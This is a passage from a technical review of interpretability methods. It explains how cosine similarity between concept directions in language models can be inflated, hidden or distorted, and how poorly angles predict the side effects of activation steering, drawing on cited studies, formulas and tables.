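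To illustrate the second half, let c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose these four activations of length 1 are equally common.

| Activation (rounded) | Reading along c | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.77) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, −0.7, 0.39) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.7, 0.39) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.2, 0.77) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Each value of one reading occurs equally often with each value of the other, so the readings are independent even though the directions are only 53 degrees apart. The second coordinate tends to be negative when the first is positive, which exactly offsets the overlap between the directions. If the coordinates varied independently, the same directions would give correlated readings.

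## What an average cosine can hide or invent

To judge whether a model generally represents concepts independently, researchers often average the cosine over many pairs of concept directions. This average can be close to zero even when many pairs overlap strongly, and well above zero even when the concepts are unrelated. How researchers choose and process their texts can also distort the individual cosines.

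### Positive and negative cosines cancel

Take n concept directions of length 1 and call their mean m. Their sum has a squared length of n²‖m‖². Multiplying out the same sum gives n, from each direction's product with itself, plus the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The mean cosine is therefore

(n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1).

When n is large, the average cosine is close to ‖m‖², the squared length of the mean of the n unit vectors, so it shows only how far the directions lean the same way. The average is 0 for four orthogonal directions, but it is also 0 if two of them have a cosine of 0.9, the other two have a cosine of −0.9, and all the remaining pairs are orthogonal.

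The sign of a cosine between two concept directions depends on which pole of each concept the researcher names first. In Llama-3.1-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that "collaboration versus sabotage" has a cosine of 0.87 with the good–bad mode and "exploitation versus mutual respect" has a cosine of −0.80. The mode therefore contributes 0.87 × −0.80 = −0.70 to the cosine between these two concepts. Writing "mutual respect versus exploitation" instead would change this contribution to +0.70.

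Renaming one trait can change the average cosine. The ten cosines that Bhandari and colleagues published for the Big Five personality traits average 0.01, which suggests that the trait directions are independent. If they had named neuroticism after its opposite, emotional stability, four of the cosines would have changed sign and the average would have been 0.39. The root-mean-square cosine, which ignores signs, is 0.42 under either name.

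Feature Stories has a similar gap. Random sets of its concepts in Qwen3-8B have an average cosine of about 0.07, but the 10.3 effective modes correspond to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31. Renaming poles could lower the average to about zero or raise it to at most 0.24, the share of the largest mode, but it would not change the root-mean-square. Including every direction together with its reverse would give an average of exactly −1/2,071 in any model, because m would be zero.

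An average also depends on how many entries each topic has in the list. Feature Stories has 36 concept pairs about reasoning and the quality of solutions, which give 630 comparisons within that class, but only 3 about styles of humour, which give 3 comparisons. Adding ten near-synonyms of honesty would raise the average without any change in the model. Averaging within each class first reduces this effect, and publishing the root-mean-square cosine and the full distribution shows whether positive and negative cosines have cancelled out.

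### One baseline for every concept

Suppose a researcher extracts a direction for "opera" by subtracting the mean activation over neutral texts from the mean over texts about opera, and does the same for "cats". If the three means are equally far from one another in activation space, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at the neutral mean. These sides are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the two calculations have only the neutral mean in common.

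More generally, if both concepts lie at a distance D from the baseline and at a distance s from each other, the cosine is

1 − s²/(2D²).

An unusual baseline makes this worse. The cosine is 0.875 if the neutral texts are twice as far from each concept as the concepts are from each other, and −1 if the baseline lies halfway between the two concepts. Drawing a fresh sample of neutral texts for each concept doesn't help, because the samples have nearly the same mean.

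Measurements from Feature Stories show how large the effect could be in a real model. Matched stories share a situation, which Scherbakov and colleagues measured as the average of the two poles minus the average of all stories. They compared this shared part with the contrast between the poles. In Qwen3-8B the two were nearly orthogonal, and in the middle layers the shared part was typically 0.95 times as long as the contrast.

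Suppose someone used these stories but contrasted each pole with the average of all stories instead of with its opposite. If the contrast has length 1, each of the two directions would contain the whole shared part, of length 0.95, and half the contrast, with opposite signs. Their cosine would be

(0.95² − 0.5²) / (0.95² + 0.5²) = 0.57.

Warm and cold would appear similar. The direction for warm would also have a cosine of only 0.47 with the direction obtained by contrasting warm with cold. Contrasting every concept with its own matched opposite avoids both problems.

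### Directions that share a drift

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Researchers sometimes take the resulting change in the model's activations as the direction for whatever the examples taught. The unmodified model is then the baseline for every concept, and every direction includes any change that fine-tuning causes regardless of the examples.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for a different trait, and measured how the average activation changed on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these directions of change were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84. A shared axis accounted for about 52 per cent of each direction's length. If the remaining parts were unrelated, that axis alone would give every pair a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27.

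Their behavioural tests on newer models also point to a drift that does not depend on which trait the training targets. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to teach no particular trait. The traits they measured still shifted, by about half as much as they typically did when the training targeted some other trait.

Hunter and colleagues then removed the shared axis from every direction. Traits that their analysis of behaviour had placed at opposite ends of a scale, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, still had directions no more opposed than those of random pairs. Comparing with random pairs is better than counting negative cosines, because removing the mean direction forces many cosines below zero whatever the traits are. But the test is fairly weak evidence about opposites, since these traits are not opposites in the way that warm and cold are.

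Training one copy of the model towards each trait and another away from it would be a cleaner design. Subtracting the second copy's activations from the first's cancels any drift the two share, just as subtracting the activations for cold stories from those for warm ones cancels the situation the stories share.

### Anisotropy and dominant coordinates

Raw activations have a shared component too. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the average cosine between random activations in 21 models. At the layers the paper focused on, this average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.9 between the activations for two words can therefore mean that the words are no more alike than a random pair.

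A shared offset is a different problem from variance concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen3-8B, random activations had an average cosine of 0.99, and two principal components covered 98 per cent of the variance. OPT-6.7B also had an average cosine of 0.99, but it took 3,477 components to cover the same share. Subtracting the mean activation removes the offset but not the concentration, which can still produce large cosines. In the extreme case where all vectors lie in a plane, even random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.71.

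The high-variance directions may have little to do with the property under study. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text from Qwen3-8B's activations. In one band of layers, probes using the two main components did no better than guessing, while probes using the remaining directions were 96 to 99 per cent accurate. A cosine between raw activations in those layers would depend mostly on the two components that did not help identify the language.

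Sometimes a single coordinate dominates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between random tokens into the contribution of each coordinate:

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. In the final layer it averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that shared only a value of 180 in that coordinate would have a cosine of about 0.99.

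Dominant coordinates can also determine which tokens look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from a late layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. Yet the coordinates that dominated the cosine did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. These coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text.

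Difference-in-means removes a constant offset, but a coordinate with very high variance can still dominate the result. Suppose one coordinate responds to punctuation and has a standard deviation a hundred times that of the others. If warm texts contain slightly more punctuation than cold ones, a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation in that coordinate adds as much to the warmth direction as a shift of a full standard deviation in any other coordinate. A second concept whose texts have the same imbalance will then appear related to warmth. Feature Stories directions are spread over the equivalent of several hundred coordinates, so this effect is unlikely to explain their overlaps.

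*All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, offers a way to tell when such a step is needed. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In ten models, the best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with human similarity labels by only 0.001. In the other nine, a single coordinate had more than 1 per cent of the total variance, and the improvement was 0.055. Projecting out the dominant directions restored most of what cosine had lost in those nine.

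Standardising changes the inner product, so the resulting cosine measures something slightly different from the original. Researchers can report both values, along with the contributions of the largest coordinates.

### Centring can erase the answer

Subtracting the mean activation from every activation doesn't change difference-in-means directions. Subtracting the mean *concept direction* from every concept direction, however, sets m to zero, so the averaging formula gives an average cosine of −1/(n − 1) for directions of equal length.

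Suppose five directions all have the same cosine c with each other. After subtracting their mean, every dot product is −(1 − c)/5 and every squared length is 4(1 − c)/5, so every cosine is

−1/4.

The centred cosines don't depend on the original value c. Five directions with pairwise cosines of 0.9 give the same result as five orthogonal ones, so we can't tell from the centred values whether the five concepts are entangled in angle.

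Contrasting each concept with the average of all the others has the same effect, because the result is the centred direction multiplied by a constant. The built-in average cosine is only −0.006 with 171 emotion words, but it is −0.25 with five traits and −1 with two. Centred cosines can still show which concepts are closer to each other than the rest are, using −1/(n − 1) as the zero point, where n is the number of concepts.

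### Concepts that occur together in the texts

Concepts that occur together in the texts get overlapping directions, and the formula used earlier for essay scores has a short derivation. Suppose the model's representation vectors for warmth and empathy, a and e, are orthogonal and have length 1. Half of the texts are warm and half are empathetic, and the correlation between the two labels is ρ. Code each label as +1 or −1. Warm texts then have an average empathy of ρ and cold texts have an average of −ρ, so the two difference-in-means directions are

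2a + 2ρe and 2e + 2ρa.

Their cosine is

2ρ / (1 + ρ²),

which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that the two labels agree in three quarters of the texts, which could easily happen with ordinary writing about warm people.

Without noise in the activations, a least-squares probe would avoid this error. Its weights for warmth would be a, because a · f gives the warmth label exactly, and its weights for empathy would be e, so the cosine would be 0. Adding random noise to each coordinate, with the same variance as the labels, raises the cosine between the two best probes to 0.53, and it approaches 0.8 again as the noise grows. A ridge penalty on large weights has the same effect.

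Even an ideal probe does not recover a concept's representation vector when the vectors overlap. In the toy example, the warmth and empathy vectors had a cosine of 0.96, but their exact probes had a cosine of −0.96. A better method is to run the regression the other way, fitting each activation as a constant plus the warmth label times one vector plus the empathy label times another. This estimates a and e without bias whatever the correlation ρ between the labels, as long as it is not perfect and no third concept varies with them. Correlation does make the estimates noisier, multiplying the variance of each by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 at ρ = 0.95.

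If two properties always occur together, no method can separate them using those texts alone. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* illustrates this with an imaginary language sample in which the only verbs are "walk", always plural, and "goes", always singular. The choice of verb reveals whether it is singular or plural, even if the model stores the two facts at right angles, so a probe for grammatical number could succeed by detecting the verb instead. To separate them, the paper combines the verb part of one activation with the number part of another, which creates combinations missing from the sample. With stories, a researcher can ask for the missing combinations directly, such as warm characters who misread everyone's feelings.

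### Noise shrinks cosines

Limited data has the opposite effect and makes related concepts look independent. Random noise makes both estimated directions longer without adding to the dot product between them. If the true cosine is c and the split-half agreements are r₁ and r₂, the measured cosine is therefore about

c × √(r₁r₂).

Feature Stories directions from 8 stories per pole typically have an agreement of 0.43, which would make a true cosine of 0.9 appear as 0.39. With 128 stories per pole, it would appear as about 0.83.

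Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements for the two directions, corrects for the shrinkage. If the cosine comes from the full set of texts but the agreements come from halves, each r first has to be converted to 2r/(1 + r), because the full set has half as much noise. For Feature Stories this raises the agreement from 0.995 to 0.9975, so the correction barely changes the cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy.

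The correction assumes that the two estimates have independent noise. Reusing the same neutral texts for both concepts breaks that assumption, because the random error in the neutral mean enters both directions. If that error makes up half of each direction's noise and the true cosine is 0, the measured cosine is (1 − r)/2, or 0.29 at r = 0.43. Dividing by 0.43 raises it to 0.66, further from the true value. Extracting one concept's direction from the first half of the data and the other's from the second half avoids the problem. Scherbakov and colleagues compared neighbouring concepts this way.

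More data removes random noise but not differences between kinds of text. The median cosine between a concept's direction extracted from one genre and its direction extracted from the other nine was about 0.92. For one language against the other four, it was about 0.95. A researcher who extracts a warmth direction from letters and an empathy direction from speeches will therefore tend to underestimate how closely the two are related.

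### Dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders add another choice, the number of directions in the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn texts into vectors. Small dictionaries sometimes merged concepts. For example, one direction in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

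They traced one case through dictionaries of several sizes, describing the directions in the smaller ones as mixtures of those in the largest. With 512 directions, one direction responded to at least 88 per cent of the inputs for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, "ab" and "ap" had their own directions, but each still contained part of the general direction for "a", with weights of 0.36 and 0.34. If the directions in the largest dictionary are orthogonal, the cosine between "ab" and "ap" is 1 with 512 directions, about 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.12 with 2,048, and 0 in the largest dictionary, although the model is the same throughout.

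Many directions are more stable than this. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. But Peng and colleagues counted a cosine of 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a direction could match even if its cosines with other concepts changed a lot.

The training method can also favour right angles. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard sparse autoencoders for vision models produced dictionaries whose cosines cluster tightly around zero. Another design, which picks directions one at a time to explain what the earlier ones did not, gave a much wider spread on the same models. Near-orthogonality in a standard dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model stores concepts that way. Training can also make concepts look entangled when the model keeps them orthogonal. *How Optimality Structures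 Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that the learned directions slightly mix such concepts if they are correlated, though the mixing vanishes as the training penalty approaches zero.

Comparing the same two concepts across several dictionary sizes, and across two training methods, shows how much of a cosine comes from the dictionary.

### Text length

Averaging over more tokens makes any two texts look more alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Averaging keeps μ and shrinks the noise, so two unrelated texts of m and n tokens have an expected cosine of about

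1 / √((1 + k/m)(1 + k/n)), where k = σ²d/‖μ‖².

They tested the formula on random vectors with d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, which gives k = 41. The formula predicts these values:

| Tokens in the two texts | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 30 | 0.55 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.96 |

None of these vectors contains any meaning. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variation in how close other programming languages appeared to Python, whose programs tend to use fewer tokens.

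Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of token activations without averaging them first. In one of the code models, using it reduced the explained variation from 72 to 13 per cent and reversed the direction of the relationship. But Holmström and colleagues found that anisotropy inflates CKA, and that across their 21 models it had almost no relation to how well skills transferred between languages. CKA also compares sets of activations, so it cannot replace the cosine between two concept directions.

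For difference-in-means, μ cancels and text length mostly affects the amount of noise. But activations also vary with token position, so if warm texts are consistently longer than cold ones, the warmth direction will include some of that variation. Matching text lengths across the two sets prevents this.

### Wording, format and persona

Texts about a concept tend to use particular words. In Feature Stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. If stories about politeness also use "sorry" often, the directions for politeness and admitting an error may overlap because of that word.

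The masking test puts a rough limit on this effect. Replacing the most distinctive words left the direction for "utilitarian push" with a cosine of 0.78 to the original, so the part that changed accounts for 1 − 0.78² = 0.39 of the squared length. If two concepts shared this much of their direction through wording alone, their cosine would be 0.39. For directions that stayed at 0.96, the limit is 0.08. When Scherbakov and colleagues masked the same number of randomly chosen words instead, all ten cosines stayed at 0.98 or above, so the larger changes came from the distinctive words, not from masking itself.

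Presenting the same stories in a different format shifts many concept directions together. Ten components accounted for 71 to 75 per cent of the shift across all 1,036 concepts, compared with less than 1 per cent for random shifts. The researchers attribute this to a change in register, the style of language suited to a situation. Extracting two concepts in different formats adds this shift to only one of them, which distorts their cosine.

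The persona a model adopts matters too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports re-extracting the directions for traits such as assertiveness after prompting a model to adopt different personas. A trait's direction changed with the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits. An angle between warmth and honesty measured in the default assistant may therefore not hold when the model is writing as a villain, and a researcher has to extract both directions again to find out.

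### A checklist for reported cosines

- Name both poles of every concept, and don't use one baseline for several concepts.
- Publish the root-mean-square cosine and the distribution next to the average.
- Compare the result with random sets of concepts from the same list, as well as with 1/√d.
- Measure how strongly the concepts correlate in the texts, and write texts for the rare combinations.
- Extract the two concepts from separate samples, and give the split-half agreement of each.
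- Use the same layer, format, text length and persona for both concepts, then change one of these at a time and report how far the cosine moves.

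## Whether angles predict what happens when a concept is changed

As in the toy example of warmth and empathy, the cosine between two concept directions predicts how much of a push along one shows up in the reading along the other. If v and u have length 1, adding αv to an activation f moves the reading along u by

u · (f + αv) − u · f = α(u · v).

What the model writes also depends on the layers that follow. Suppose they turn a small change v into Wv, where W is a matrix, and a probe vector r at a later layer measures the second concept. The push then changes that concept by

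α r · (Wv).

This equals α(u · v) if the later layers don't alter the change (W is the identity) and r equals u. Otherwise the cosine can be wrong about both the size and the sign of the effect. For example, suppose warmth is (1, 0), formality is (0, 1), and the later layers turn every change (x, y) into (x + 0.5y, y − 0.5x). Pushing warmth by 1 gives (1, −0.5), which lowers formality. Pushing formality by 1 gives (0.5, 1), which raises warmth. Both effects are nonzero even though the cosine is 0, and no cosine could predict their opposite signs because it is the same whichever concept comes first.

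### Steering words along 32 semantic axes

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested the prediction on the same axes they had compared with survey ratings. They asked each model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with "beautiful" or with "ugly", began the answer with "I find piano to be more", and recorded the probabilities of the two adjectives. They did this for 360 words on 32 scales. Then they steered each word along one axis and asked about the others. If the axes for beautiful–ugly and soft–hard have a positive cosine, pushing "piano" towards beautiful should also make the model more likely to call it soft.

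They added the axis only to the tokens of the word itself, with a push 0.33 times as long as the word's activation. They did not add it to the token that predicts the answer, so steering had to work by changing how the model represented "piano" rather than by directly forcing "soft" into the output. They measured spillover as the change in the probability of the positive adjective, reversing the sign for negative pushes and then averaging over words and both directions.

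The cosine between two axes strongly predicted the sign and size of the spillover in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters and in two Qwen3 models. In the smaller Qwen3 model, many spillovers looked close to zero because the model was almost certain of its answer. Adding 0.5 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.5 by 0.12, but raises a probability of 0.99 by only 0.004. The cluster around zero disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the effects in log odds.

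Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of steering on the targeted axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore reject the smaller spillover as evidence that larger models keep concepts more separate. They describe the difference in susceptibility between the two models as tenfold. Lower cosines could not explain a drop of that size, because the typical cosine in the 70B model is at least 0.15 and no cosine can exceed 1. Dividing the spillover by the effect on the target gives a fairer comparison. If later layers changed nothing and the model's answers were equally sensitive on both scales, this ratio would equal the cosine regardless of how susceptible the model was to steering.

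In an earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) altered the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. They tested 301 words and 28 axes in three Gemma 3 models, shifting each word's vector by 0.35 times its length and then restoring the original length. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged over ten pairs of opposites per axis and over both orders of the two answers. Spillover again rose roughly in proportion to the cosine in all three models. For the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points. The change had to pass through every layer, so later layers do not always destroy the relation between angle and effect.

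These results are good evidence that overlaps between axes matter for a model's judgements about words. But much of the overlap comes from a shared good–bad dimension, and neither study tested whether the relation holds when that dimension is removed. Pushing a word towards "good" may make every favourable adjective more likely, which would produce a strong correlation even if the remaining differences in angle predicted nothing.

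### Sixty-seven behaviours in generated text

Cosines did much worse in a test on longer text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) extracted difference-in-means directions for 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for, which left 47 to 52 steering vectors per model. For each vector, they generated 20 replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths, and another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's scores against steering strength.

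Between 33 and 50 per cent of these effects were statistically significant, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause the effects.

The raw cosine explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, in the order the models are listed above. Correcting the cosine did not help consistently. Removing the main component shared by all the directions raised the figure for Gemma-3-12B from 1 to 23 per cent, the best result of the several corrections tried, but lowered it for Qwen from 19 to 3. Most of what the cosine predicted in Qwen therefore came from one shared component. The good–bad dimension raises the same concern about the semantic axes.

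Some pairs of behaviours also had effects of opposite sign on each other, which cosine similarity cannot predict because it has only one value per pair. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had one positive and one negative effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues also note research showing that orthogonal directions can influence each other through later layers.

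A cosine also does not measure how easily the affected behaviour changes. Which behaviour was affected alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in side-effect size, while which behaviour was steered explained 5 to 15 per cent. Two behaviours can have the same cosine with a steering vector and respond very differently if one of them changes under almost any steering.

Ong and colleagues built a forecast from the two things that the cosine omits. Using ordinary replies without steering, they fitted a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one and trained a probe vector r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is r · (Wv). The table gives the rank correlation between each type of forecast and the measured side effects for a behaviour left out of the fit.

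| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| The same after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Steering vector and probe, r · v | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| With later layers modelled, r · (Wv) | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| With the measured change in place of Wv | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Highest score that noise would allow | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

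Modelling the later layers improved the forecast in all three models. Replacing Wv with the change steering actually caused improved it only a little more, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the probes. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. This is accurate enough to help decide what to check, but far less accurate than repeating the measurement would be.

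One likely reason the cosine worked so well for words and so poorly here is the outcome being measured. Kozlowski and Boutyline's question has two possible answers, which name the two ends of an axis, and the model answers immediately after reading the steered word. In a long reply, each early change affects everything the model writes next. About 64 per cent of the variation in Ong and colleagues' effects followed a single pattern, from terse replies to elaborate ones with more initiative, explanation and step-by-step help. In replies without steering, the leading pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10 per cent of the variation in the same behaviours. So behaviours that vary fairly independently without steering can change together when the model is steered.

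A misleading cosine could do the most harm in safety checks. Some developers compare a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction and treat a low cosine as a sign that steering will not weaken refusals. Ong and colleagues tested 26 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B and found that the correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.24, depending on the test setup. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that a steering vector is safe.

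### Separate features with shared effects

Concepts in ordinary text are related, so it is hard to say which side effects a model should avoid when one concept is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A sentence in the past tense does not have to be negative or scientific, and the researchers could set how strongly two values, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated in the training sentences.

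In several kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most features responded to only one concept, although a concept was usually spread over about ten features. By the standard correlational scores, the concepts were well separated.

For each value, such as past tense, they then took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest normal strength. A probe at the last layer measured how the log odds of every value changed. They defined *selectivity* as the size of the change in the intended value's log odds divided by the total size of the changes for all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the mean selectivity for each type of autoencoder at two levels of correlation in the training sentences. A *shift* autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of activations, and a *top-k* autoencoder keeps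 only a fixed number of the strongest features.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Steering past tense can disturb nine unrelated values: two for voice, three for sentiment and four for domain. At a selectivity of 0.29, each of them moves on average 1/(0.29 × 9), or 38 per cent, as much as the intended value. At 0.84, the best mean in the table, each moves 13 per cent as much. A second score, *independence*, compares how strongly a value is affected by its own feature and by features for other concepts. Mean independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29 for selectivity and 1.67 for independence. Stronger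 correlation in the training sentences did not consistently lower either score, so correlated data cannot explain most of the spillover.

Two features steered together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The predicted and actual changes matched with an R² of 0.98 or higher in every case. This sounds like independence, but any linear response would produce it, since

r · W(v + u) = r · (Wv) + r · (Wu)

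whatever the angle between v and u. Additive effects show that two interventions do not alter each other's results. Each can still change many concepts.

Mueller and colleagues tested correlational scores and did not compare their results with cosines, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about angles. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also push activations outside the range the model usually encounters, and a feature that detects a concept well may not be good for steering. The experiment does show that features can be cleanly separated in how they respond to text without being cleanly separated in what they change.

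*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five independent directions for agent behavior in a much larger model, but steering mostly changed a single tendency, whether the model acts or asks the user first. Two of the directions were orthogonal and had equally accurate probes at the same layer, but only one steered the model effectively.

### Similar directions and causal links across layers

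Researchers also use cosines to trace how a concept at one layer gives rise to a concept at the next, taking similarity between two dictionary directions at neighbouring layers as a sign that one feature produces the other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this in Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They trained one dictionary on the residual stream before layer 8, another on what the layer's feed-forward block adds, and a third on the residual stream afterwards. They then found 262,735 triples in which an existing feature and an added feature together predicted a resulting feature.

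To test each triple, they deleted the added feature and measured how much the resulting feature changed. They called the effect strong if the change was at least two standard deviations.

| Triples in Pythia-160M | Number | Share with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 14.5% |
| Cosine of at least 0.7 between the added and resulting features | 3,211 | 70.2% |

A high cosine made a strong effect almost five times as likely, though 30 per cent of the high-cosine pairs had no strong effect. The larger problem was that a search by cosine would miss most strong effects. In 88 per cent of the 38,125 triples with strong effects, neither the existing feature nor the added one had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the result. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would still miss 62 per cent.

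The cosine between two features compares only the directions in which they write. Droste and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the features are ever active on the same token, or whether one changes the other. Two features can also jointly activate a third that isn't very similar to either. Suppose the existing feature writes (1, 0, 0), the added one writes (0, 1, 0), and the third has the direction (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and switches on only when its dot product with the activation exceeds 1. The first two contribute 0.6 each, so the third switches on only when both are present. Deleting the added feature switches the third off completely, although the cosine between those two is only 0.6.

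The pattern was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. There, 54 per cent of the strong effects had both cosines below 0.7, and 19 per cent had both below 0.4. The search selected triples in which two features were active together, so these percentages don't describe all causal links in either model. The results from both models still support using a high cosine as a reason to look for a causal link, but not using a low one to rule a link out.

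### Small overlaps that add up

Comparing concepts two at a time can also miss how much one concept overlaps with a whole group. Suppose v is the sum of 25 orthogonal unit vectors, scaled to length 1. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√25 = 0.2. Removing any one of the 25 directions from v leaves 98 per cent of its length, but removing all 25 reduces it to zero.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* found a similar result when it built steering directions from several families of material and measured how they changed what models reported about themselves. Directions from descriptions of risk dispositions kept 72 per cent of their effect, on average, when the researchers removed the part shared with one other family, but 7 per cent when they removed everything shared with all the other families at once. For Big Five personality profiles, the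 figures were 76 and 33 per cent. Pairwise tests alone would have suggested that both families worked mostly through components of their own.

The evidence for separation was stronger for the two families whose directions changed the models' choices. Those directions were nearly orthogonal, and removing what each family shared with the other left 92 per cent of the effect, which is consistent with the angles in this case.

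### Forcing directions apart

If overlap causes spillover, making the directions orthogonal before steering should reduce it. When Bhandari and colleagues did this to all of their Big Five personality directions, the overlap fell but steering weakened, so they orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Extraversion and openness qualify, with a cosine of 0.682. Agreeableness and neuroticism also qualify if the threshold applies to the cosine's absolute value.

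Making one direction orthogonal to another unavoidably changes it, unless the two are already orthogonal. If the cosine between v and u is c, removing the part of v that lies along u leaves a vector whose cosine with the original v is √(1 − c²). Making openness orthogonal to extraversion would therefore leave it with a cosine of 0.73 with its original direction. Making it orthogonal to all four other traits would lower this to 0.65, by my calculation from the published cosines.

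Splitting the correction between two traits changes each direction less than applying it all to one. If the extraversion and openness directions each rotated by the same amount, both would keep a cosine of 0.93 with their original directions.

Bhandari and colleagues do not report how much steering dropped, so it is unclear whether this geometry explains the drop. They suggest that related traits share a component that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing this component pushes activations outside their natural range. Semantic axes give some evidence that the shared part carries meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token vectors, which reduces overlap between axes, the average correlation between the axes and human ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

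Making steering vectors orthogonal to each other may also be the wrong goal. Adding a steering vector v changes the second concept by r · (Wv), which equals (Wᵀr) · v. To leave that concept unchanged, v must be orthogonal to Wᵀr, the probe vector r mapped back to the steered layer. Making v orthogonal to the second concept's steering vector guarantees this only if that vector points in the same direction as Wᵀr. Otherwise, the correction can weaken the intended effect without removing the unwanted change to the second concept.

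Better source text may prevent some side effects without any correction. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted two directions for each of 20 behavioural patterns, one from a model's final responses and one from written reasons for acting that way. Directions from the reasons gave cleaner control and were less likely to bring in unrelated qualities such as dismissiveness and low engagement.

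### Combining 171 pairs of traits

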